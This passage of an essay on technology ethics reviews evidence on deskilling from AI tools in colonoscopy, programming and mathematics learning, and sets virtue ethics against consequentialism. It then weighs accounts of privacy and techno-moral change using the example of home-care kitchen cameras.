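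Swierstra stresses that the distinction is a matter of degree and that powerful groups use it to decide which complaints to take seriously. Scientists may be able to calculate how far a genetically modified plant will spread, while the public disagrees about whether that matters. Engineers once hardly noticed sustainability, but it has since "hardened" into a standard they have to meet. Deskilling may be hardening in medicine, where researchers can count what doctors miss. It remains soft in home care, because nobody records the worries a more practised carer would have had. Most of the evidence on deskilling therefore comes from tasks that produce a score.

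### From a tool to a lost skill

Deskilling can begin when a tool does part of a task and people practise that part less. They then perform worse when the tool is unavailable. Eventually, fewer people can tell when the tool is wrong or teach the skill. None of these steps is inevitable. A hospital can make its doctors work without the tool one day a week, and some skills survive years of neglect.

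Aviation shows how uneven the losses can be. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of evidence about AI and human judgement, reports that automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but has made pilots worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. A test of manual control alone would have missed this decline, and pilots most need the weakened skills when the automation stops working.

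Losing a skill also differs from never acquiring it. A radiologist who read scans unaided for twenty years and then came to rely on software may notice that she has become slower, and practice may restore what she has lost. A trainee who has always used the software has no earlier skill to regain, and no earlier unaided work that researchers could compare with her current work. They would have to compare her with people who trained without the software, and there may be none once every hospital uses it.

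### Doctors who already had the skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those they did in the three months after, when it was on for some days and off for others.

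Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

Something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. With the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found unaided a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. A loss of skill could explain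 this second fall only if the software failed to make up for the loss, whereas a change in the patients would explain both falls. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. That would harm patients just as much, but a doctor can presumably recover her concentration faster than her expertise.

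A newer trial supports this more hopeful reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which they found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

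| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in either group. They point out that when the doctors' unaided work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling may therefore be temporary.

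The Norwegian trial could have missed a small lasting loss. Two of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, and the doctors judged polyp size by eye. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning over the months might have hidden some decline. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the Polish finding needed confirmation from more studies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also mentions a randomised trial in which this type of software did not help doctors find more growths.

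### Learners who may never acquire it

The evidence about learning is stronger because researchers can randomly assign people to use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

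The programmers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average, and the others 67 per cent. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, suggests that the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them.

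Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
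| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had picked up in half an hour. Those who scored lower might have caught up after a month of using Trio at work.

Larger experiments in mathematics had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one, participants worked on fractions with or without an AI assistant, which was removed without warning for the last three problems. Those who had used it solved 57 per cent of these problems, compared with 74 per cent for the rest. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the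 earlier problems, and people with AI could solve enough of those without knowing any fractions. After the researchers corrected this in a second trial, the gap was smaller, at 71 per cent compared with 77 per cent.

In that second trial, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had never had the AI. Again, nobody was assigned to ask for hints. Participants also had no financial reason to answer correctly, so some of the difference may reflect effort rather than ability.

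A trial in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), gives better evidence that the form of help matters. Pupils with unrestricted AI did better while practising but worse when later tested alone. An AI tutor that guided pupils step by step largely prevented this harm. However, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that such guarded help has not yet made people better at working alone than those who practised without AI. People may also avoid the harder option if an easier one is available. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for more AI help when each request cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone.

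### Where people may have gained skills

Other studies report gains. Choudhuri and Houck (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37 per cent described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12 per cent described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents. Developers also said they had learned new skills with AI's help. These findings are self-reported, and someone who can do a task with AI may still be unable to do it alone.

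An experiment with almost 1,000 management consultants illustrates the difference. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper that warns about deskilling, reports that consultants with AI performed better on unfamiliar data-science tasks than those without. But according to Shen and Tamkin, the consultants lost this new ability when they lost access to the AI. The researchers who ran the experiment compared the AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

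AI may still speed up learning for people who use it to supplement practice rather than replace it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them qualified for major contests that ban AI. The results fit the idea that these contests admit people who combine AI with practice and exclude those who replace practice with AI. Yao points out that two programmers with very different skills can produce the same work with AI's help. An employer who looks only at that work would not learn which of them could spot a mistake in it.

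### The case from virtue ethics

So far, the reason to care about a lost skill has been that someone may need it. Virtue ethicists offer another. Their central question is what sort of person one should be, and they answer it by describing virtues such as honesty, courage and compassion. Gorichanaz (2022), in *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*, explains that on this view people acquire virtues through practice, much as they learn a trade, rather than being born with them. They also need practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. Without it, someone who tries to be brave may only be reckless.

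If people become good by practising, a machine that takes over the practice could affect their character. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014). Automation made the knowledge of twentieth-century machinists and artisans less valuable, while other workers acquired new skills. Vallor argues that something similar could happen to moral skills, which people need to develop practical wisdom and a virtuous character. Her examples include automated weapons, new media and social robots.

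A home carer who regularly sits with a frightened old man learns patience by practising it. She finds out which questions calm him and which make him feel like a child, partly by getting it wrong. If she is called only when a monitor detects a fall, she will have fewer chances to learn this. Some of the people she cares for will suffer as a result, but a virtue ethicist would add that the carer herself has lost something, because she may become slow to notice distress, in her own family as well as at work.

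Vallor does not claim that technology must make people worse. A monitor that took over the paperwork could leave carers more time to sit with residents. But Vallor worries that market and cultural forces do not currently favour such outcomes. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, also by Vallor, takes a stronger position: the only acceptable use of AI is to support people's own moral and intellectual improvement. Read literally, this would rule out software that sorts parcels, which seems too strict.

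Virtue ethicists also claim an advantage when nobody can foresee results. Vallor makes this argument in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), which draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist thought. As Gorichanaz presents it, consequentialists need forecasts that no one can supply, and people who follow rules need to know which rules will suit a changed world, while people with good judgement can respond to whatever happens. In 2005, for example, hardly anyone could have said whether it would be good for everybody to join Facebook. Vallor describes seven practices for developing this judgement, including learning by doing, examining oneself, and paying attention to what matters morally.

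Steen, Sand and Van de Poel (2021), in *Virtue Ethics for Responsible Innovation*, apply the idea to the people who create new technology. They think virtue ethics can help reconcile the care and caution that responsibility seems to demand with the speed and risk that innovation seems to demand, because it concentrates on the innovators themselves. They begin by asking whether well-known innovators are virtuous or vicious, and mention that Steve Jobs was known for temper tantrums and for making employees afraid. Innovators can control their own conduct from the first day, whereas, as Sand (2018) stresses in *The Virtues and Vices of Innovators*, they control and foresee little of what follows from their work.

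This is a good reason to want honest and careful innovators. An engineer who listens to bad news and admits mistakes will be useful in almost any future. But honesty and care are not enough for her to predict whether home monitors will lead neighbours to stop visiting. Practical wisdom therefore has to include some foresight, and virtue ethicists still depend on forecasts, though less than strict consequentialists do. Strict consequentialists can also recommend honesty and care, because these traits usually have good results, just as they can support a ban on looking through the camera.

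Vallor's *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), which concerns autonomous systems in war, applied the idea of moral deskilling to soldiers. Hovd's *Tools of war and virtue* (2023) raises another objection to Vallor's account, arguing that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing the right traits. In home care, for example, a council that has closed its visiting service cannot respond to loneliness, however observant its remaining staff are. If Hovd is right, protecting the budget for visits would do more good than training carers to be compassionate. The two explanations are compatible, though, since carers who never visit have little opportunity to practise compassion.

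### A tool that never fails

When a tool sometimes fails, an assessor can calculate what a lost skill costs. Suppose doctors working alone find growths in 28 per cent of patients. With new software they find them in 32 per cent, but once they are used to it they find them in only 22 per cent without it. Let *a* be the share of examinations in which the software is working. The new arrangement does exactly as well as the old one when:

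32*a* + 22(1 − *a*) = 28, so *a* = 0.6

If the software works more than 60 per cent of the time, doctors find growths in more patients than before, despite the deskilling. The more reliable the software, the less the doctors' own skill affects the number of patients in whom they find growths, and if the software always works, their skill has no effect on that number.

Imagine an earpiece for home carers that analyses a resident's face and voice and tells the carer whether the resident is frightened, in pain or bored, and what to say. It is always right, it never breaks down, and no one can misuse it. After thirty years, no carer can tell these things without it. The residents are as healthy and content as before, and the carers enjoy their work just as much.

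A strict consequentialist who values only welfare would see no loss. If the earpiece also saves a few months of training, she would call it an improvement. She would object if carers missed using their own judgement or if residents felt neglected, but in this example neither happens.

Another strict consequentialist might count skill as good in itself. She would say that the earpiece has a bad result even though nobody is less happy, because a valuable skill has disappeared. She would weigh this loss against any gains. Suppose 1,000 carers each lose a skill worth 2 points, for a total loss of 2,000. If they use the time saved on training to learn languages and music worth 2,500 points in total, she would welcome the earpiece. She would have to explain why the skill is worth 2 points, and a critic could accuse her of merely consequentializing the virtue ethicist's verdict.

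A virtue ethicist would care which skill people are losing. She might not mind if perfect software took over finding growths in the bowel, since a doctor who relies on it can still be honest, brave and kind. The earpiece is different because it replaces the attention through which a carer comes to understand another person, and learning the cello in her spare time would not make up for that loss. Virtue also involves doing the right thing for the right reasons, and a carer who repeats what a voice tells her may not know why her words are comforting.

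The residents might also object. Many people want someone to understand them, and would be dismayed to learn that their carer was repeating a machine's words. A consequentialist who values satisfying preferences would count the unmet preference as a bad result even if the residents never found out. People disagree about what counts as a result, so it is harder than it looks to design a tool that replaces this skill without worsening the results.

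A consequentialist who values only welfare can question whether our unease about the earpiece is reliable. We formed our attitudes in a world where tools fail and inattentive carers hurt people, and we may find it hard to set this experience aside. Few readers today regret being unable to recite an epic poem from memory, which suggests that people stop valuing a skill once they can safely do without it.

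The virtue ethicist can answer that reciting poems was never as central to good character as noticing someone's fear. She might also say that people who have lost a skill are poorly placed to judge its value. This second answer is risky because if she dismisses the opinion of everyone who has lived without a skill, almost nobody is left who could show her that she is wrong.

### What data could settle

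Several disagreements about deskilling are factual. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work both with and without AI, in random order. If researchers also tested the doctors at intervals after removing the AI, they could see how quickly any lost performance returned.

To find out which skills trainees fail to acquire when they learn with AI, researchers could randomly assign them to unrestricted AI, guided AI or no AI, and test them a year later. The test should include cases where the AI is wrong, because a trainee may do well alone and still trust a wrong answer from the AI. Such trials are urgent in fields where nearly everyone may soon train with AI, because it would then be hard to find trainees who learn without it.

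Vallor's account also depends partly on facts. If carers who relied on monitors remained just as good at recognising distress, there would be less reason to fear moral deskilling in home care. Researchers could test that ability by asking carers to judge recorded conversations with residents whose feelings were known. They could test Hovd's explanation by comparing councils that kept their visiting services with those that closed them. Researchers would find it harder to establish whether virtuous innovators cause less harm, because they would first have to measure virtue without looking at the results.

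Surveys could show how many residents want a carer who understands them unaided. A consequentialist who counts preferences would have to consider the results, but a virtue ethicist might think that people had come to want the wrong thing. If every trial showed that the earpiece left everyone just as happy, a consequentialist who values only welfare and a virtue ethicist could accept the data and still disagree about whether the carers had lost anything that mattered.

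## Privacy: a harm to be counted, a right, or a value that technology changes

The full-time monitor films visitors, who are in much the same position as the carers with the perfect earpiece. A visitor who never learns about the camera feels no worse, and if nobody misuses the footage, her life goes on as before. Whether she has lost anything depends on why privacy matters.

De Jong counts privacy among AI's indirect effects on society, and some losses of privacy belong there. If insurers, employers and shops could all buy footage from people's kitchens, even people who had never owned a monitor would find it hard to keep an illness to themselves. But a camera also affects privacy directly. An assessor should therefore consider privacy at every level, since the council may already have bought the hardware by the time she reaches the last one.

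Calling a loss of privacy an "effect" also leaves open whether it is bad because of its consequences or regardless of them.

### Three accounts of what is wrong

On the simplest account, losing privacy is bad because it causes harm, most obviously through exposure. The American judge Richard Posner, in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008), considers a stranger who has private photographs of a woman. If he only looks at them, he does her no practical harm, but she may be distressed if she finds out, and Posner counts that as a harm even if it has no rational basis. If he blackmails her, or publishes the photographs to destroy her career, she has a different and stronger grievance. But distress alone can be severe. *Who Watches the Watchers?* (Schneier, 2006) describes a case where a camera had filmed a woman in her flat for several hours as she undressed and bathed. The judge said that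 the thought of it had almost ruined her life.

Manipulation is another harm. A company that can tell from the video when a resident is lonely could choose that moment to sell her a more expensive service. People may also censor themselves if they think someone is watching. The judgment document in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a European human rights case about mass surveillance, includes the argument that people need to do some things unobserved to develop moral autonomy, and that a democracy needs morally autonomous citizens.

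Other philosophers think people have a right not to be watched or listened to without permission. They think violating this right is wrong even if no harm follows, just as someone who lets himself into a stranger's house and disturbs nothing has still trespassed. The Prindle Institute (2016) describes a hidden bedroom camera whose recordings are shown in a small village in Asia to people the victim will never meet. She could object to the invasion of her privacy or to the use of her image without her consent. The visitor to the kitchen could make both objections if the company trained its software on her picture.

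Some people who value privacy do not think anyone has a right to it. A society without any privacy would be unpleasant, but no society could exist if its members knew nothing about one another. These sceptics conclude that privacy is a good that societies should provide to some extent, rather than a right.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a third account, contextual integrity, most fully in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She thinks people care more about whether information flows according to the norms of the setting than about whether it stays secret. To describe a flow, an assessor identifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her drinking, but not to tell her employer. If a new technology changes any of these elements in a way that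 breaks the setting's norms, there is a presumption against it. But Nissenbaum allows that a new flow may be justified despite breaking existing norms if it serves people's interests, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did.

This explains how someone can have a claim to privacy in the middle of a street. After a road accident, paramedics may have to cut away a man's clothes in front of a crowd. They need to see his injuries, but a bystander who shares a photograph of him shows his body to people who have no part in his care.

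### An observer whom nobody discovers

The three accounts differ on cases where someone spies on another person and the spying has no further effects. *The virtuous spy* (Allen, 2022) defines spying as secretly monitoring or investigating another person's beliefs, intentions, actions or capacities. Spying doesn't have to involve lying or special equipment.

Boonin (2017) discusses Gerald Foos, a motel owner near Denver who reportedly watched his guests in secret for several decades. Foos called this harmless because the guests didn't know about it. Boonin thinks he was wrong. But the case is an imperfect test of whether undetected watching is harmful, because Foos told a journalist, who wrote a book about him. In an essay in The Point, Lowry Pressly imagines a bored hacker on the other side of the world who sees everything you type, never does anything with it, and has no effect on your life.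 The home monitor could have a similar observer, such as a technician who watches one resident in her kitchen every evening, keeps no recording, tells nobody, and dies without anyone finding out.

If harm has to be something the resident experiences, or something that interferes with her plans, the technician has not harmed her. Some philosophers accept this and conclude that what they call perfect voyeurism is not wrong. They would still severely punish any voyeur who is caught, because discovery can do grave harm. As with the earpiece, they can also say that we formed our attitudes in a world where such behaviour is usually dangerous.

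Someone who believes in a right to privacy would say that the technician wronged the resident on the first evening. One reason, which the philosopher Stanley Benn gave in *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons* (1971), is that a secret observer deceives someone about her situation. The resident decides whether to sing, cry or walk about in her nightdress on the assumption that she is alone. The technician has made that assumption false for his own purposes, so she can no longer make the choice she thinks she is making.

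Pressly tries to show that the hacker also harms you, arguing that who you are depends partly on how others see you. Once the hacker knows that you secretly love graffiti, you can never again be someone whom nobody sees as a graffiti lover, so you have lost a possibility. I would be surprised if you could lose it without noticing, but Pressly thinks you can.

This argument has trouble explaining what is special about spying. If you confess to a friend that you love graffiti, the friend knows you as someone who loves it, just as a spy would, but nobody thinks the friend has harmed you. Pressly at first denies that consent is the issue, but later concedes that the harm of someone knowing you may be inseparable from your not having allowed it, which brings his account close to Benn's.

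The resident accepted the camera so that a nurse could help her after a fall, but the technician views the pictures for his own amusement. On Nissenbaum's account, this is wrong because it breaks the norms of home care, even if nobody finds out. The judgment depends on what those norms are, so it could change if they do.

Slaw's *R. v. Jarvis* (2019) describes a Canadian case about a man who filmed female students and a teacher with a camera hidden in a pen. Canadian law makes it an offence to secretly observe or record someone for a sexual purpose when that person can reasonably expect privacy. The offence, as quoted, does not require that they find out or suffer harm. Someone who considers privacy a right may take this as support, but a consequentialist can reply that a law is easier to enforce, and deters more people, if prosecutors do not have to prove harm.

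### How a strict consequentialist can reply

A strict consequentialist who judges acts by expected value can point out that the technician did not know he would escape discovery. If the risk was 1 in 1,000 each evening, his chance of being caught within 300 evenings was 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. This is a good argument against real voyeurs, but it fails if we suppose that discovery was impossible. It also makes the wrong depend on the odds of discovery, so a technician who was better at avoiding discovery would do less wrong.

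She can also defend a strict rule against watching, as she could for the call centre's nurses. The rule would give her a reason to condemn the technician's character and to sack him if she could. But if she judges each act by its own outcome, she still has no objection to what he did. She may even have to approve of it, because if only pleasure and pain count, he made the world slightly better as long as he enjoyed his evenings more than he would have enjoyed television.

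The consequentialist's best reply is to count more than pleasure and pain. As with the earpiece, if she values satisfying preferences, she can object to an unmet preference that the resident never discovers. Pettit could add that the resident was denied respect, because her privacy depended on the technician's goodwill. With either answer, a consequentialist can condemn the technician without relying on the risk of discovery. Neither would satisfy someone who thinks an engineer may not secretly film one customer even to expose two rivals who do the same.

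### Small losses spread over many people

Even an assessor who is sure that privacy matters only because of harm may fail to count the harm, because most losses of privacy are small and easy to leave out. In the comparison of the two monitors, filming a visitor without consent was a thousandth as bad as a fall. An assessor who ignored anything less serious than a hundredth of a fall would enter zero for every visitor, although filming all 40,000 of them was as bad as 40 falls.

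Assessing products one at a time makes this worse. A supermarket knows what a woman buys, a phone company knows where she goes, and the monitor company knows when she is at home. Each might pass an assessment, but someone who combined their records could work out that she was ill or having an affair.

Self-censorship is especially easy to miss, because nobody keeps a record of what people decided not to read.

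In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tried to measure whether government surveillance deters people from reading about sensitive subjects online. In June 2013, newspapers began to report, from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet communications on a huge scale. Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after the news, over 32 months in all. Views had risen to about 3.0 million a month just before June 2013. They fell to about 2.2 million within two months and were still below 2.5 million more than a year later.

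The timing fits self-censorship, but Penney could not ask the missing readers for their reasons. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have increased interest in terrorism shortly before the leak, in which case some of the fall was a return to normal. If readers were frightened off, each lost only a few minutes of reading, but the loss to public debate could still be large because citizens have to judge their governments on these subjects.

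Penney's result is awkward for anyone who counts only this kind of harm. The agency was already monitoring people before June 2013, but people could not censor themselves in response to a programme they had never heard of. By this measure, the newspapers caused the harm by revealing the programme, and secret surveillance is better than surveillance that people know about. A consequentialist can plausibly answer that secrecy has worse results in the long run, because citizens cannot stop officials from abusing a secret programme, but this answer relies on another forecast.

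### When a technology changes what privacy means

An assessor who counts every small loss has to know what counts as a loss, and a technology may also change that. Techno-moral change is a change in moral norms or values that a technology helps cause. *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (Kudina, 2023) gives the example of glass office doors, which lead colleagues to expect openness from one another and to value privacy less.

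Technology can also make people value privacy more. *Research Is Not a Private Matter* quotes the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1890 that the intensity of modern life had made solitude and privacy more essential. They were worried partly about newspapers that printed gossip and new cameras that could photograph people without their cooperation.

Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, think many ethicists overlook such changes because they treat values as ready-made. Some take privacy from a list in a European treaty, and others ask the people concerned to state their values. Boenink and Kudina argue that people work out what privacy means to them by dealing with particular situations, so neither a list nor a single interview will capture it. They leave open whether their view leads to moral relativism.

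In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2018) examined online discussions of Google Glass, a computer with a small display and a camera worn like spectacles, to see what people meant by privacy. They wanted an alternative both to speculating about distant futures and to waiting until a technology is in wide use. They concluded that people were articulating new meanings of privacy rather than simply applying a fixed one.

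Glass would have this effect because people can usually tell when someone raises a phone to film them, but a person wearing Glass might be recording during an ordinary conversation. Someone who had thought of privacy as keeping strangers out of her house or medical records now had to decide what she could expect from a friend wearing Glass across a café table. In her later book, Kudina argues that a technology can lead people to reaffirm what they already meant by a value, shift its emphasis, question its usual definition, or find a new meaning in it.

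The study is better evidence of what people said than of a lasting change in their morals. People who choose to comment online may differ from those who don't. What looks like a new meaning of privacy may also be an old principle applied to a new device, since the principle that people should be asked before they are recorded applied to tape recorders long before it applied to glasses. Companies have since sold millions of camera glasses, so researchers could repeat the study to see whether people who encounter the glasses every day still talk about privacy in the same way.

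### Writing a techno-moral scenario

Kudina and Verbeek studied a change that had already begun. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010) proposed a method for writing scenarios of changes further in the future. They thought existing methods neglected how morality changes along with technology. According to 4TU's description of a Dutch research project on such scenarios, scenario writers often rely on technologists' judgements and depict societies in which nobody disagrees.

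Arnaldi (2018), in *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios*, sets out the method in three steps:

1. **Sketch the present.** The writer describes the technology, what is technically feasible, and the moral beliefs and practices that now apply to it. She also looks up how people dealt with similar disputes in the past.
2. **Generate a controversy.** She sets the promises made for the technology against the objections they are likely to provoke, using the familiar arguments about consequences, rights, justice and the good life.
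3. **Bring it to a close.** She weighs these arguments and works out one or more plausible ways for the dispute to end. People might redesign the device, change their moral expectations, or introduce new penalties and incentives.

The writer can then look further ahead by repeating the second and third steps, starting from the changed morality. She presents the result as a short story so that readers can imagine what the change would be like for particular people. Boenink and colleagues used the method to explore how biomedical nanotechnology might change the moral rules for experiments on humans.

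Arnaldi, who added questions about responsibility to the method, illustrates it with the example of Frans, a 45-year-old Dutch financial analyst. Doctors have used brain implants for decades, and Frans's father has one for Parkinson's disease. Frans's boss wants him to get an implant that will improve his attention and let him download training. She promises that it will make him more productive, and he hears that his pay will rise. The company pays for the senior managers' implants but not for his, and Frans worries that he can afford only an unreliable model, that he will never be able to switch it off, and that he will miss the satisfaction of learning through effort.

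In one ending, manufacturers pay large fines for unsafe implants and workers sue their employers. In another, insurance compensates people whose implants fail. In both, Frans gives in and gets the implant, because at least three colleagues have quietly had it to improve their evaluations and he has a mortgage to pay.

These scenarios describe how morals might change, not whether the change would be good. The story of Frans suggests why someone has to ask that question. If a survey ten years later found that most analysts approved of implants, a reader who knew how Frans came to accept his implant would hesitate to conclude that his objections had been mistaken.

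### Approval that comes from habit

Cameras in kitchens raise the same difficulty. Suppose an assessor scores life in a town with and without the cameras, first by the standards people hold today and then by those they would hold after living with cameras for twenty years. The scores are invented.

| Standard | Town with cameras | Town without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 60 | 75 |
| After twenty years with cameras | 90 | 50 |

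By today's standard, the town should refuse the cameras. If it installs them anyway, its residents will eventually think it was right. A council could therefore introduce a technology over people's objections, wait, and then cite their later approval as evidence that it was right all along.

Swierstra and Rip identified two opposing arguments that people use at this point. One, the argument from habituation, is that people often object to new things and later find them normal. For example, in vitro fertilisation horrified many people in the 1970s but horrifies few now. Unease about kitchen cameras may be only unfamiliarity, which would be a poor reason to let people fall. People who have lived with the cameras also know more about them than people who have only imagined them.

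According to the argument from moral corruption, part of what is wrong is that people will stop objecting. They may lose something valuable along with the ability to notice that it is gone. People have also grown used to practices that later generations condemned, such as child labour, so getting used to a practice cannot show that it is acceptable.

Each argument proves too much on its own. The argument from habituation would make anything people eventually tolerate acceptable. The argument from corruption depends on today's standards being right, but earlier technologies helped form those too. For example, someone used to sharing one room with a large family might have thought our wish for separate bedrooms unfriendly.

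A better approach is to find out why people changed their minds. Suppose 70 per cent of residents object to kitchen cameras when the council introduces them, and only 20 per cent object ten years later.

| Possible reason for the fall | How to check | What the approval is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The leaks they feared did not happen | Compare their fears with the security record | A good deal, if the record is reliable |
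| They cannot refuse without losing their carers' visits | Offer the visits without the camera | Little, if many then remove it |
| The strongest objectors have left the scheme | Interview the people who left | Less than the survey suggests |
| They have forgotten life without a camera | Switch some cameras off for several months, with consent, and ask again | Uncertain until they have made the comparison |

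These checks can often distinguish a change of mind caused by experience from one caused by pressure, but they can't settle every case. After a few months without a camera, some residents might feel relieved and others anxious. A critic could say that the anxious residents had become too dependent on the camera to judge, but dismissing their opinion has the same drawback as dismissing the opinion of people who have lost a skill.

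### Which standard each position can use

A strict consequentialist who values only welfare has a standard that does not change with people's opinions. She can say that habituation makes the cameras less harmful, because residents no longer mind them. But suppose fitting a shutter costs £10 a home, and a campaign to make residents stop minding the lens costs £1 and removes the same distress. She must then accept the unattractive conclusion that she should choose the campaign, unless it has other bad effects. A consequentialist who values satisfying preferences has to decide whether to count the preferences people have now or those the technology will give them. She could count only preferences that people would keep after trying both ways of living, but for an emerging technology nobody has yet tried both.

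People who believe in rights can hold that secret filming is wrong even in a town where everyone has stopped objecting. But they need to define the right carefully. The Canadian offence protects people who can reasonably expect privacy. If "reasonably expect" means "have good grounds to predict", the protection shrinks as cameras spread, and a company could weaken the right by violating it often enough. To avoid this, they have to define the right by what people are entitled to expect, not by what usually happens. They can still accept that a resident who freely agrees to a camera gives up some of her own privacy, but she cannot give up her visitors'.

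Nissenbaum's account allows norms to change, as long as the new flows of information serve the purposes of the setting. This test gives a clear answer while those purposes stay the same. If home care is meant to help people live as they wish, selling footage to insurers does not serve that purpose. But if councils come to see home care mainly as a way to prevent accidents, constant filming may seem to fit, and the assessor will need a reason to prefer the older purpose.

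There may be a minimum of privacy that does not depend on any one technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anthropologists have found cultures protecting privacy in different ways, through concealment, seclusion or secret ceremonies. This suggests that the wish to be unobserved at times is older and more widespread than our ideas about data. It does not show how much privacy people need, or whether it must cover particular places, such as a kitchen.

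An outcomes-oriented ethicist can begin without choosing one of these theories, but she needs some standard to call a result good or bad. If she predicts only that residents will be satisfied in twenty years, she has chosen the later standard over today's. She could instead give the council both rows of the table and explain what would move people from one to the other. The council could then begin with a few hundred homes, keep the visits going, and ask residents again while it can still remove the cameras.
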